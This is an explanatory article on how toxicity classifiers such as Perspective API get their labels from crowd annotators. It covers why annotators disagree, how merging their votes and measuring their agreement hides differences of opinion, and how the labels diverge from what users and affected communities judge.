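# Toxicity labels and users' judgements: why annotators disagree and what the disagreement means

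## How a comment gets a toxicity label

A toxicity classifier is a program that takes a piece of text, usually an online comment, and scores how toxic it is. The most widely used definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that builds tools for online discussion. Under this definition, a comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave the conversation. This covers much more than hate speech, which targets people for characteristics such as race or religion, so a comment mocking somebody's spelling can also be toxic.

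Publishers and platforms use toxicity classifiers because they receive more comments than moderators can read. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, recall that many platforms rapidly adopted automated moderation at the start of the 2020 pandemic. Designers first intended the classifiers for comments already online, where a high score could send a comment to a moderator. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues, 2024) describes how platforms increasingly also use them to prompt writers to reconsider a comment before posting it. Social scientists use the scores to measure incivility across millions of posts, and developers of language models use them to filter training text and grade outputs.

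Nobody has managed to write rudeness down as a set of rules. A list of swear words, for example, misses polite insults and flags friendly swearing. Developers instead pay people, known as annotators, to label thousands of comments, and then fit a statistical model that reproduces those labels as closely as it can. The model's score for a new comment is in effect a prediction of how the annotators would have labelled it.

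The annotators' judgement becomes the standard of correctness. The end users, who read and write comments on the site where the classifier runs, normally have no part in setting that standard. Annotators often disagree with one another, but the usual training set holds only one verdict per comment, so ten people's differing opinions of a comment have to be reduced to one before the dataset is finished.

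### The Wikipedia personal-attacks corpus

Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, divide toxic speech detection into four steps: sampling comments, having people annotate them under guidelines, turning the text into numerical features, and fitting a model. A well-documented case is the Wikipedia corpus that Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017), from Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation, built in *Ex Machina*. Every article and user page on Wikipedia has a talk page where editors argue about it. The researchers extracted 63 million comments from these pages, written between 2004 and 2015. They used the edit history because other editors tend to remove personal attacks from the live pages quickly.

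The researchers could not label all 63 million comments by hand, so they took a random sample of 37,611. Annotators judged only 0.9% of these to be attacks, and at that rate 10,000 labelled comments yield about 90 examples. To get more examples, the researchers added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments around each block. Annotators judged 16.9% of these to be attacks. The whole corpus has 115,737 comments, 11.7% of them attacks by majority verdict.

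Some shortcut for finding toxic comments is hard to avoid because harmful posts are rare. Garg and colleagues cite an estimate that such posts make up no more than 3% of Twitter. But two thirds of the Wikipedia corpus comes from people whom administrators had already punished, so the administrators' views on what deserves a block influenced which comments the annotators saw.

The annotators came from Crowdflower, a website that paid people for small online tasks. They answered the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" and could tick whether the attack was aimed at the recipient, aimed at a third party, or only quoted. The researchers used only the yes or no answer. At least ten annotators labelled each comment, and the 4,053 annotators labelled an average of roughly 285 comments each.

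### Where the disagreement goes

Wulczyn and colleagues first reduced disagreement before the labelling started, when they chose the wording of the question. They tried several versions on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the highest agreement. This is reasonable, since an unclear question makes people disagree about what it means, and that disagreement is not useful. But a wording can also raise agreement by steering people towards the obvious cases, or by leaving out the part of the idea on which they really differ. The agreement figure is the same either way, and the paper gives neither the rejected wordings nor their scores, so readers can't tell how much of each kind of disagreement the choice removed.

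Next, before starting, each annotator had to answer ten test questions from a set the researchers had written with a balance of attacks and harmless comments. Anyone who scored below 70% was excluded. More test questions appeared among the real ones, at a rate of one in ten, for as long as the annotator kept working. Rob (2017), a blogger with knowledge of the platform, points out that this must have required hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers, and that people could continue only while they kept getting them right. He puts the chance of a deliberately bad or misinterpreted result at under one in a million.

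Test questions with known answers are a reasonable way to screen out spammers and people who misread the task, but using them assumes that the known answers are right. A careful annotator who sees banter where the designers saw an attack also fails the question. If passing a ten-question test takes seven correct answers, someone who agrees with the designers on 80% of such questions passes 88% of the time, while someone who agrees on 60% passes 38% of the time.

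The researchers report that the test excluded about the worst 2% of contributors, so either the questions were easy or very few contributors held views far from the designers'. The first seems more likely, given how much the same annotators disagreed about the real comments. The test questions probably filtered out little disagreement in this corpus, but they could filter out much more in a dataset whose designers put borderline comments in the test.

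Later projects moved from excluding annotators to scoring them. *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (2020) introduced a corpus of about 44,000 comments with labels for attributes such as sarcasm and condescension, and reports benefits from using annotator trustworthiness scores on such subjective material. When these scores depend on giving the expected answers, an annotator who consistently disagrees counts for less, and there is no record of an exclusion for anyone to question.

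The researchers then cleaned the Wikipedia data. They deleted labels where the same worker had called a comment both an attack and not an attack, and dropped comments that most workers flagged as not being in English. Both steps seem reasonable. The researchers lost far more information afterwards, when they merged each comment's ten labels into one.

### Seven out of ten

Suppose seven of ten annotators call a comment an attack and three do not. Traditionally, the dataset records the majority label as (0, 1), with no weight on "not an attack" and full weight on "attack". A soft label instead records the share of annotators who chose each answer, (0.3, 0.7).

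Majority labelling gives this comment the same label as one that all ten annotators condemned. It also labels a comment that four of ten found offensive as harmless, the same as one to which nobody objected. Split votes are common. Wulczyn and colleagues found that most comments in their corpus did not get unanimous judgements, and they allowed that personal attacks may have no single true class. They trained classifiers on both majority and soft labels, and those trained on soft labels did better. Later work has taken this result much further.

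The choice of label also changes what a classifier's score means. A classifier trained on soft labels predicts the share of annotators who would call a comment an attack, so 0.7 means about 70% of them. A classifier trained on majority labels predicts the probability that most annotators would. The two scores can differ widely for the same comment. If 70% of the whole pool of annotators would call a comment an attack, the chance that at least six in a random panel of ten would do so is about 85%, and the chance of a majority approaches 100% as the panel grows. A site owner could therefore mistake a score of 0.95 from a majority-trained classifier for near-universal condemnation when a third of readers would not call the comment an attack.

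Soft labels also have limits. A share of 0.7 from ten people is an estimate of the share in the whole pool, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.40 to 0.89. A soft label also omits which annotators disagreed. If three annotators dissent on each of two comments, the shares alone do not show whether they were the same three people. Individual labels with an identifier for each annotator are needed to find out, and thus to distinguish a careless vote from a settled difference of opinion.

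The best reason to prefer the majority label is that it is highly repeatable, at least among people from the same pool, and repeatability is valuable in training data. *Ex Machina* reports a further experiment in which 8,000 comments were labelled twenty times each. The researchers split each comment's labels into two random groups of ten and checked how well one group predicted the other's majority verdict. Given one comment that the second group's majority called an attack and one that it did not, the first group ranked the pair correctly 98.5% of the time. A single annotator did so 88.5% of the time.

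The exact shares were less repeatable. The rank correlation between the two groups' shares (1 for identical order, 0 for unrelated) was 0.71, and for a single annotator it was 0.54. Neither figure shows whether the outvoted annotators were mistaken, because a view held by 30% of the population would also recur reliably and be outvoted every time.

Jigsaw eventually accepted much the same criticism. Its fourth public competition for builders of toxicity classifiers used the Wikipedia comments again. According to the announcement, individuals may have "their own bar for toxicity" and majority voting "discards meaningful information". Expert annotators therefore compared two comments at a time and marked the more toxic one, instead of judging each comment separately. People with quite different bars can still agree on which of two comments is more toxic. The method is weaker when both comments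 are harmless, because people often choose between them at random.

### Measuring agreement

The percentage of comments to which two annotators give the same label is a badly misleading measure of agreement on toxicity. Toxic comments are rare, so two annotators can reach a high percentage by agreeing that ordinary comments are fine, even if they disagree about which comments are toxic.

Take two annotators who each mark 5% of comments toxic, and who choose those comments by rolling dice. They both say "toxic" on 0.25% of comments (0.05 × 0.05) and both say "not toxic" on 90.25% (0.95 × 0.95). They agree on 90.5% of comments without having read any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the room above chance the annotators have used:

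kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators who each marked 5% of comments toxic at random would agree on 90.5% of comments. If two real annotators mark comments toxic at the same rate and agree on 92%, their kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Another version of kappa sets chance agreement at one half for any two-way choice, however rare one of the answers is, and gives 0.84 for the same annotators. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how chance agreement was defined.

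Krippendorff's alpha rests on the same idea, stated in terms of disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how often two labels for the same comment differ. Expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset would differ, regardless of which comments they belong to. Krippendorff's alpha suits crowdsourced data because it can be calculated even when many annotators have each labelled a different subset of the comments.

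For the Wikipedia corpus, Wulczyn and colleagues report an alpha of 0.45, which they describe as in line with other crowdsourced studies of toxic behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that 12% of the labels were "attack". Two labels drawn at random would then differ 21% of the time (2 × 0.12 × 0.88). An alpha of 0.45 means that annotators disagree 55% as often as random labels would, or on just under 12% of comments, so two annotators would agree on about 88%. But nearly all of that agreement concerns harmless comments. When one annotator calls a comment an attack, which is the case that matters to a moderator, a second would agree only about 52% of the time.

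Alpha depends on the sample as well as on the annotators. For example, annotators might each flag 80% of the comments that are widely regarded as attacks and 3% of all others. Their alpha would be 0.16 on a collection in which 1% of comments are attacks, as in Wikipedia's random sample, but 0.62 on one in which 17% are attacks, as among the blocked users. Comparisons of alpha between datasets therefore need care, and so do verbal scales on which 0.16 is "slight" agreement and 0.62 is "substantial".

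The use of these coefficients also assumes that each comment has one correct label and that disagreement is measurement error. *Ex Machina* presents inter-annotator agreement as a check on quality, and quotes a definition on which different observers with common instructions should produce the same data "within a tolerable margin of error". The assumption may be right, but the coefficient cannot show that it is, because an alpha of 0.45 can come from careless annotators or from careful ones who have different ideas about what counts as an attack. At the end of the paper, the researchers acknowledged that they knew little about their 4,053 annotators, whose idea of a personal attack might differ from the Wikipedia community's, and they left open the question "who defines the truth for the property in question?"

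### Civil Comments

Much of the later research relies on the other corpus, Civil Comments, which is about sixteen times as large. It comes from a commenting plug-in of the same name for news sites. The plug-in shut down in 2017, and its public comments remained as an open archive. According to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, the comments date from 2015 to 2017 and come from about 50 English-language sites. The archive already included civility ratings from the commenters themselves. Jigsaw added toxicity labels from paid annotators, and these became the standard training target.

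*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting dataset, Civil Comments, which contains 1,804,875 comments, 8% of them toxic. Annotators chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". If a comment was a reply, they did not see the comment it replied to. The published value for each comment is the fraction of annotators who found it toxic, so the labels are soft. This fraction does not distinguish "Toxic" from "Very Toxic" or show how many annotators chose "Hard to Say".

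The number of annotators per comment varies more than on Wikipedia. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports 3 to 10 annotators per comment, but up to thousands for some because of Jigsaw's sampling and its efforts to improve accuracy. A fraction of 0.67 may therefore be the view of two people out of three or a precise measurement of a large group's opinion. The same article reports that Jigsaw also released the individual annotations, and that it thought weighting annotators by expertise or background might improve accuracy but left that to others.

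Agreement is lower here than on Wikipedia. In *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification*, Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) calculated a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.136 for toxicity in the original labels. One of their examples is a comment that congratulates an opponent on another great "zinger" and calls him an amusing fellow. One annotator may read this as harassment and another as dry wit, and the paper treats both answers as valid.

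It is hard to tell how much of the gap between 0.45 and 0.136 reflects real differences of opinion, because toxicity is a broader notion than a personal attack and four answer options allow more disagreement than two. The Wikipedia researchers had also added extra comments to their sample that were likely to be attacks.

Dutta and colleagues tested whether the crowd workers were to blame for the disagreement by giving 50 of the comments to ten annotators with experience of subjective labelling. The six with at least five years' experience reached an alpha of 0.27 on toxicity, and the four with one year reached 0.40. On profanity, the same groups reached 0.59 and 0.81, so they agreed fairly well on whether a comment contained bad language and much less well on whether it was toxic. The groups were tiny and the researchers picked the comments by their level of earlier disagreement, so the exact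 values should carry less weight than the contrast within each group.

### Perspective API

Most people who have encountered a toxicity classifier have encountered Perspective API, usually without knowing it. An API is a service that other programs call over the internet. For example, a news site sends Perspective a comment, and Perspective returns a number between 0 and 1. Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017, after the Wikipedia collaboration, and made it free. By February 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021). Its customers included the *New York Times* and Vox Media.

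In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, and compared the service's public definition of toxicity with the scheme annotators used. Under the public definition, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion. The annotation scheme required only one of these conditions, so an annotator could label a comment toxic for rudeness alone or for its likely effect alone.

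The public definition requires a comment to meet both conditions, while the annotation scheme requires only one. A foul-mouthed joke between regulars on a football forum is rude but drives nobody away. A courteous argument that people of some religion have no place in public life may make members of that religion leave. A strict reader of the public definition might pass the joke because it fails the second condition, and might hesitate over whether the argument meets the first. Under the annotation scheme, either comment counts as toxic because it meets one condition. The "or" rule can only add toxic labels, so an end user who holds to the published definition will find some of Perspective's verdicts too harsh even if every annotator applied the scheme perfectly.

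The published wording also varied. In the version that Hartmann and colleagues quote, the comment is likely to make "people" leave. In Borkan and colleagues' version, it is likely to make "someone" want to leave, and the plug-in page of the forum software Discourse quotes the wording on Perspective's own site, which uses "you". An annotator asked about "you" consults their own reaction, while one asked about "people" has to guess how everyone else would react. A thick-skinned annotator could give different answers to the two questions without contradicting themselves.

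It is hard to guess whether a comment will drive people away, because toxic comments do not reliably do so. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there. The same comment repels some readers and keeps others engaged, so the reviewers conclude that Jigsaw's definition treats an effect that depends on the reader as a property of the text.

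Jigsaw normalised Perspective's published scores against a dataset that is half toxic and half not, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that seven in ten annotators would object to the comment, and it does not measure how bad the comment is. Reading the score as a share of people is natural, and *VentureBeat* explained the prediction of toxicity from Civil Comments that way. The proportion of toxic comments in the dataset can make a large difference. If 0.7 were an exact probability of toxicity in the even mixture, the same evidence would give a probability of about 0.17 in a collection with 8% toxic comments, like Civil Comments.

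To its credit, Jigsaw published more about its models than most commercial providers do, including evidence of their biases. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this openness is part of why the models' faults are so well known. But Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were. Without that information and the full guidelines, an outsider who finds that Perspective scores some dialect too harshly cannot tell whether the cause was the annotators, their instructions or the comments they were given.

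It may soon be too late to find out, because Perspective will run only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw will not help customers move to another service. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. As of early December 2026, the date has not changed. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the annotation guidelines and the model versions for each language before the closure, and have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text.

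The labels will outlast the service because Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on the datasets from three Jigsaw competitions. A site that switches to Detoxify still relies on Jigsaw's idea of toxicity and the merged votes of its annotators.

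## The gap between the label and users' own judgements

A dataset may label a comment toxic even though many people who read it on the site would see nothing wrong with it. The gap between the label and users' judgements is the share of users who would have labelled the comment the other way. A classifier that reproduces its labels perfectly also reproduces this gap, and the usual accuracy tests cannot detect it because they compare the classifier with those same labels.

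The gap has four sources. Annotators are different people from the site's users. They usually judge whether a comment is toxic, whereas users decide whether they want to see it. Annotators also read the comment without the conversation around it. The dataset's makers then merge the annotators' answers into a single label.

Suppose 60% of annotators find a comment toxic but only 45% of users do. The majority label is "toxic", and the gap is the 55% of users who disagree with it. If the developers had asked a large, representative sample of users instead, the majority label would have been "not toxic", and 45% of users would have disagreed. Asking representative users therefore shrinks the gap by only ten points. The other 45 points come from merging divided judgements into a single label, which some users will always disagree with. Even if users had split 60% to 40%, exactly as the annotators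 did, 40% of them would have disagreed with the label.

This assumes a large sample. In a random panel of five of these users, a majority would still say "toxic" about 41% of the time.

### People, questions and context

It is usually impossible to tell how closely a dataset's annotators resemble any site's users. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, came with no information about annotators' demographics. Only seven recorded whether annotators had experience of the subject, social media or online abuse. For toxicity, the missing information about experience may be the more serious omission, since someone who has never used a forum can easily misjudge what is normal there.

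Even two sets of paid annotators can differ a good deal. Dutta and colleagues compared the original labels for Civil Comments with labels that three other groups gave in 2022: African American annotators, LGBTQ annotators, and a control group who were neither. They divided the agreement between two groups by the agreement within them, so a value of 1 means that annotators from different groups agree as much as annotators from the same group. The three 2022 groups scored 0.80 to 0.84 with one another, but only 0.57 to 0.66 with the original annotators. The labels differed more between the original annotators and those recruited a few years later than between the identity groups, but the comparison cannot show how much of this came from the change of annotators and how much from other changes.

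The difference between the two questions shows when people write their own filters. *Promptimizer* (2025) describes a field study in which YouTube creators wrote 41 filters for the comments on their accounts. They wrote 23 of these for moderation, targeting personal attacks and threats but also spam, irrelevant comments and comments "negatively comparing past relationships". The other 18 picked out comments the creators wanted to find, such as questions about life in a wheelchair. A toxicity score would be little use for finding most of these kinds of comment.

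Jigsaw tries to connect its definition of toxicity with what users want by asking whether a comment is likely to make people leave a discussion. Dutta and colleagues asked their experienced annotators separately whether each comment would make them leave. Those with at least five years' experience agreed about as well on this (an alpha of 0.28) as on toxicity. Those with one year's experience had an alpha of 0.20, half their agreement on toxicity, so annotators can agree more on which comments are toxic than on which would make them leave.

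Moderators have to answer a third question, whether a comment breaks their community's rules. *Venire* (2024), which presents a tool for sending difficult moderation cases to a panel, calls toxicity labelling "too broad" to stand in for that task. Its researchers therefore collected a second dataset by having crowd workers apply a real rule from a subreddit (a Reddit community) to comments from that subreddit's moderation log.

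Users also know more about a comment's context than annotators do. A user can see the thread, often recognises the writer, and may know that two people trading insults are friends. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, Perspective had none of this information and gave the same words the same score wherever they appeared. It also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit, so an insult at the end of a long comment had no effect on the score.

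### A survey of 17,280 people

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people in the United States about 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the anonymous forum 4chan. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another website for small paid tasks, and paid them $1 for a survey that took a median of 13 minutes. Each survey contained 20 comments, and each comment received five ratings. (These totals work out at about 31 ratings per participant, so some people presumably took the survey more than once.)

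Participants first rated how toxic they "personally" found a comment, on a five-point scale from "Not at all toxic" to "Extremely toxic". They then said whether they would want to see that type of comment, and whether it should be allowed online. The survey asked participants what "toxic comment" meant to them and did not define it. Since the same person answered all three questions about the same comment, the data show how much the choice of question matters.

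The researchers scored 549,058 comments with Perspective and sampled more heavily from the score ranges where people in a pilot study had disagreed most. A fifth of the final sample scored between 0.7 and 0.8, while only 5% scored below 0.1 and 5% scored 0.9 or more. Because the sample favours disputed comments, the survey's rates of disagreement would be too high for an ordinary feed.

All five participants gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. This is a strict test, because one "slightly toxic" among four "moderately toxic" ratings counts as disagreement. But almost all of the comments they agreed on were ones they rated "not at all toxic". The median rating was "not at all toxic" for 53% of comments, and participants were unanimous on 28% of those, which is about 15% of the whole sample. When all five found a comment toxic, they hardly ever chose the same degree of toxicity.

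Kumar and colleagues describe another 7.5% of comments as showing widespread disagreement, because the variance of the ratings was 3.0 or more. "Widespread" is a little strong, since a single dissenter among five raters can push the variance past that threshold. Four ratings of "not at all toxic" and one of "extremely toxic" give a variance of 3.2.

Coarser questions produce more agreement, but much of it could be due to chance. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, reanalysed the raw data from 16,221 of the participants. Participants were unanimous about whether to remove a comment in 54% of cases. But only 15% of all answers called for removal, so five people deciding at random at that rate would be unanimous in 43% of cases. The alpha for these decisions was 0.14, about as low as for toxicity in the original Civil Comments labels.

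Many participants were content to leave up comments they found toxic. In Chen and Lee's data, 48% of ratings were "slightly toxic" or worse and 29% were "moderately toxic" or worse. Even if every call for removal came from that 29%, nearly half of those ratings came with no wish to remove the comment. Kumar and colleagues found much the same for people's own feeds, where participants wanted to avoid only 37% of the comments they rated at least slightly toxic. About 30% of participants never asked for a comment to be removed, and a tenth of that group had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic".

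The choice of question can reverse a comparison between groups. Chen and Lee found that women rated the same comments very slightly less toxic than men did, but were more likely to want them removed. A developer who used toxicity ratings to predict removal decisions would wrongly predict that men were more likely to want the comments removed.

### How Perspective and Instagram compared

Kumar and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic", and as flagged by Perspective if its score was above 0.75. Participants' ratings matched Perspective's verdict on 98% of comments scoring below 0.1 and 76% of those scoring between 0.6 and 0.7. At higher scores, where Perspective flagged every comment, they matched on only 37% of comments between 0.8 and 0.9 and 51% of those at 0.9 and above. Across the whole sample, the correlation between participants' ratings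 and Perspective's scores was 0.39.

These figures make Perspective look somewhat worse than it is. A comment that most people found slightly toxic counts as an error if Perspective flagged it, and the correlation would surely be higher on a sample with fewer disputed comments. A score of 0.9 also doesn't mean that nine readers in ten would object. But a moderator who removed every comment scoring 0.9 or more would have removed about as many acceptable comments as toxic ones, at least by these participants' standards.

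The researchers then examined the 200 comments with the largest errors, 100 that Perspective scored far too high and 100 that it scored far too low. Of those scored too high, 82 contained harmless profanity. For example, Perspective gave 0.83 to "holy shit, you are perfect!", which all five participants found not at all toxic. Of those scored too low, 39 were attacks on people's identity, 17 were political messages and 9 were threats. Many of these contained no swearing.

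Changes in spelling also easily distorted Perspective's scores. It scored "nofuckingbody" at 0.21 and the same words with spaces at 0.93. The shares describe its worst errors rather than its typical ones, and date from about 2020. Jigsaw has since retrained the model without numbering the versions, so it is hard to say how much has changed.

The test of Instagram was much smaller. In December 2019 Instagram had begun to warn users who were about to post a comment similar to ones that others had reported. Kumar and colleagues posted 200 comments from their survey to an account with no audience. The warning appeared for 41 of the 150 comments with a median rating of "very toxic" or worse, and for none of the 50 harmless ones. Instagram evidently preferred missing abuse to accusing people wrongly. That may be sensible for a message that interrupts somebody who is writing, but it made the absence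 of a warning weak evidence of how readers would take the comment.

### Would personal thresholds help?

If people differ so much, one remedy is to let each person choose the Perspective score above which comments are hidden. Kumar and colleagues report that these personal thresholds raised accuracy by 86% on average, in relative terms. Accuracy rose by 31 percentage points, from 0.37 with one threshold for everyone to 0.68 with personal ones.

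An accuracy of 0.37 is very low for a yes-or-no decision. It is this low because the researchers chose the common threshold to maximise the F1 score rather than accuracy. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged comments that people did not want to see) with recall (the share of unwanted comments that the filter caught). It does not include the harmless comments that the filter correctly leaves alone, so maximising it favours low thresholds. Here it favoured thresholds between 0.18 and 0.49, which flag most of the sample.

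The published figures are enough to estimate how a filter that did nothing would have performed. Let *f* be the share of comments flagged and *p* the share that participants did not want to see. With the reported precision of 0.35:

accuracy = 1 − *p* − 0.3*f*

Based on the sampling plan, thresholds in that range flag between about 66% and 91% of the comments. An accuracy of 0.37 then implies that participants did not want to see 36% to 43% of all the comments. (The paper's text swaps the wanted and unwanted comments here, but the figures fit only this reading.) A filter that flagged nothing would therefore have been right 57% to 64% of the time, and personal thresholds improved on that by only about 4 to 11 percentage points.

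Even this gain is probably overstated. The researchers appear to have chosen each person's threshold and scored it on the same 20 or so ratings, since they mention no separate test data. With so few ratings, the best threshold partly fits chance patterns that would not recur in the next 20 comments. Participants who had not rejected any comments got a threshold of 1.0, and so a perfect score almost automatically. For another 21.6% of participants, the best threshold was 0, which means hiding every comment, and few of them can have wanted that.

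Thresholds for whole demographic groups did much worse, although ratings varied with traits such as age and religion. The paper's text reports improvements of 0 to 20.6%, but its table shows that separate thresholds by race lowered accuracy by 2.7%. Thresholds by age did best, with an accuracy of 0.44, still well below that of a filter that did nothing.

None of this shows that personalisation is a bad idea, because a threshold is only a weak form of it. A threshold doesn't change how Perspective ranks comments, and someone who doesn't mind swearing but does mind attacks on their religion needs a different ranking.

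Chen and Lee offer better evidence that knowing the person helps, because they tested their model on judgements it had not seen in training. Perspective's scores correctly ranked a judgement that called for removal above one that did not 66% of the time. A model trained on the comments' text did so 74% of the time, and one that also used the judge's identity reached 84%. Some of that last gain must come from learning which people remove a lot.

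### Would representative annotators help?

Chen and Lee also simulated the other obvious remedy, choosing people who resemble the users. They repeatedly drew teams of 20 from the participants and, for each comment, used the decision that one random team member had made in the survey. They then measured how much this reduced the toxicity that each group of users perceived.

Teams that matched the US population reduced the toxicity that women perceived by 17.5% and the toxicity that men perceived by 14.9%. Teams that matched Reddit's moderators, who are mostly men, reduced it by 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users benefited less than others from every type of team (9% to 11%, against 14% to 18%), and Black users benefited least of all racial groups, even from representative teams. This fits the example of the 60% and the 45%, since a representative team mostly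 applies the majority's standards and so helps users with other standards less.

However, the simulation probably exaggerates these effects. Each comment had only about five ratings, and about 16% of Kumar and colleagues' participants were LGBTQ, so when a gay team member decided on a comment, there was about a 50% chance that no other LGBTQ person had rated it. In those cases the "group's" view was just that person's own rating, which their removal decision would be expected to match. This effect benefits larger groups more often, because their members make most of the decisions. Simulating several moderators per comment reduces the problem but does not remove it, because Chen and Lee adjusted the estimated decisions to fit the same observed pattern.

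### Evidence from the people concerned

The survey used Mechanical Turk workers, much like the people who label datasets, to represent users. It shows how much these workers differ from one another and from two classifiers, but not how much they differ from the regular readers of a news site or forum.

A direct test would show comments from a standard dataset, in their original threads, to users of the site they came from and compare the users' verdicts with the labels. Nobody seems to have done this on a large scale. The closest studies use judgements from members of the groups that the comments are about, and most recruit these people through the same paid platforms that supply annotators.

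One such study concerns ableism, or prejudice against disabled people. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 175 ableist comments, largely by searching for posts in which disabled people had called them out, and added 25 others. They asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to rate the comments from 1 to 10, using a definition of toxicity close to Jigsaw's. Disabled participants rated the ableist comments 7.07 on average, and non-disabled participants rated them 6.01. Perspective's average for the same comments, on the same scale, was 3.34.

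These averages need careful interpretation because Perspective's score is not a rating of severity, and the researchers had looked for comments to which disabled people objected. Rank correlation, which avoids the problem of scale, was only 0.36 between Perspective's scores and the disabled participants' ratings. Two other commercial classifiers, from Microsoft and OpenAI, reached 0.56 and 0.57.

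Both groups also saw much more harm than Perspective did, which suggests that better-matched annotators alone would not have closed the gap. Many of the comments were polite, and a classifier that relies on rude words will miss the harm in them no matter who labels its training data. For example, disabled participants gave a score of 8.4 to a comment that complimented somebody's fashion sense "even though you can't see".

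In other cases outsiders see more harm than the people concerned. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected labels for 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black, Jewish and Muslim people and women. Three annotators from the group and three from outside it labelled each post. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts, and when they did, the outsiders were more often the ones who labelled the post toxic, especially if it was about women, Jewish people or LGBTQ people. But for posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw. A developer therefore can't correct for the gap by making a classifier stricter or more lenient for every group.

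Some of the 27.5% is due to chance, because the panels are small. If 70% of each group would call a post toxic, two random panels of three would reach different majority verdicts 34% of the time. But chance would not produce differences so consistently in one direction, so the differences between groups are probably real. The posts are less realistic, because a language model wrote them.

Suvarna and colleagues also tested existing toxicity detectors against the labels from group members and found an average accuracy of 63.6%. Since 40% of the posts were toxic, labelling every post "not toxic" would have scored about 60%. On posts with an added conversation, also machine-written, the detectors averaged 59.6%, no better than that baseline.

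Group members disagree with each other, which makes it hard to treat their labels as the gold standard, as Suvarna and colleagues propose. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied reclaimed slurs, which are insults that some members of the targeted group now use among themselves. They recruited 21 people through networks for Black, queer and female researchers in AI, and each judged 100 posts containing a slur against their own community. Agreement was very low, with an alpha of 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. These values are rough because only six to nine people judged each slur, but they give no sign of a common standard within any of the three communities.

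For each post, participants said whether they would want a moderation system to report it as hate speech if the writer belonged to their community, and whether they would if the writer did not. For posts with the n-word, the average gap between Perspective's identity-attack score and the share of participants who would want the post reported was 0.14 if the writer was an outsider and 0.42 if the writer was Black. In effect, Perspective scored every post as if an outsider had written it. Adding annotators from the community would not fix this alone, because they would also need to know who wrote each post.

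In *You Don't Know How I Feel* (2021), Kim, Razi and colleagues argue that third-party annotators of cyberbullying cannot fully understand the people involved. Models built on those people's own view found significantly more of the bullying posts. Counting only the bullying posts found leaves out false alarms, so part of the gain could come from flagging more posts overall.

Insiders are biased judges too. Platforms collect many reports from users, who, unlike annotators, judge content in context and unprompted. But *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) states in its title that these reports often favour the user's own group. A classifier trained on them instead of annotators' labels would partly learn which groups have the most active defenders.

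Volunteer moderators know their community and its rules, and they come closest to having an agreed standard. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) found that moderators on Reddit dispute one in seven moderation cases among themselves. The disputes often concern behaviour such as trolling, where the user's intent is hard to read, and almost half of them involve a decision by an automated tool. This is far less disagreement than crowd workers show on toxicity, but moderators do not normally give five independent verdicts on every comment, so many disagreements may go unnoticed.

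## Random error and stable disagreement

When three of ten annotators disagree with the other seven, they may have made a mistake or they may hold a different opinion. We can't tell which from a single round of labels. Having the same people judge the same comment again helps, because they are more likely to repeat an opinion than a random mistake.

### The random-error hypothesis

Traditional aggregation treats disagreement as error. Under this hypothesis, each comment has one true label, and each annotator misses it with some probability *e* that does not depend on who the annotator is, how the other annotators answered, or what the same annotator answered last time.

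If annotators disagree only because of random error, they should contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. Two labels for a comment differ when exactly one of them is wrong. If *e* is the error rate, this happens with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), whether the labels came from one person or two. If annotators err 15% of the time, both rates are 25.5%.

If the hypothesis is right, errors should also be unrelated to personal traits, so knowing an annotator's age or politics should not help predict their labels. As more people label a comment, the share who call it toxic should settle near 15% if the comment is harmless and near 85% if it is toxic. No comment should stay evenly split unless everyone is guessing.

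Most comments in the Wikipedia corpus received split votes, but this is compatible with random error. Ten annotators who each independently err 15% of the time would be unanimous on only about 20% of comments.

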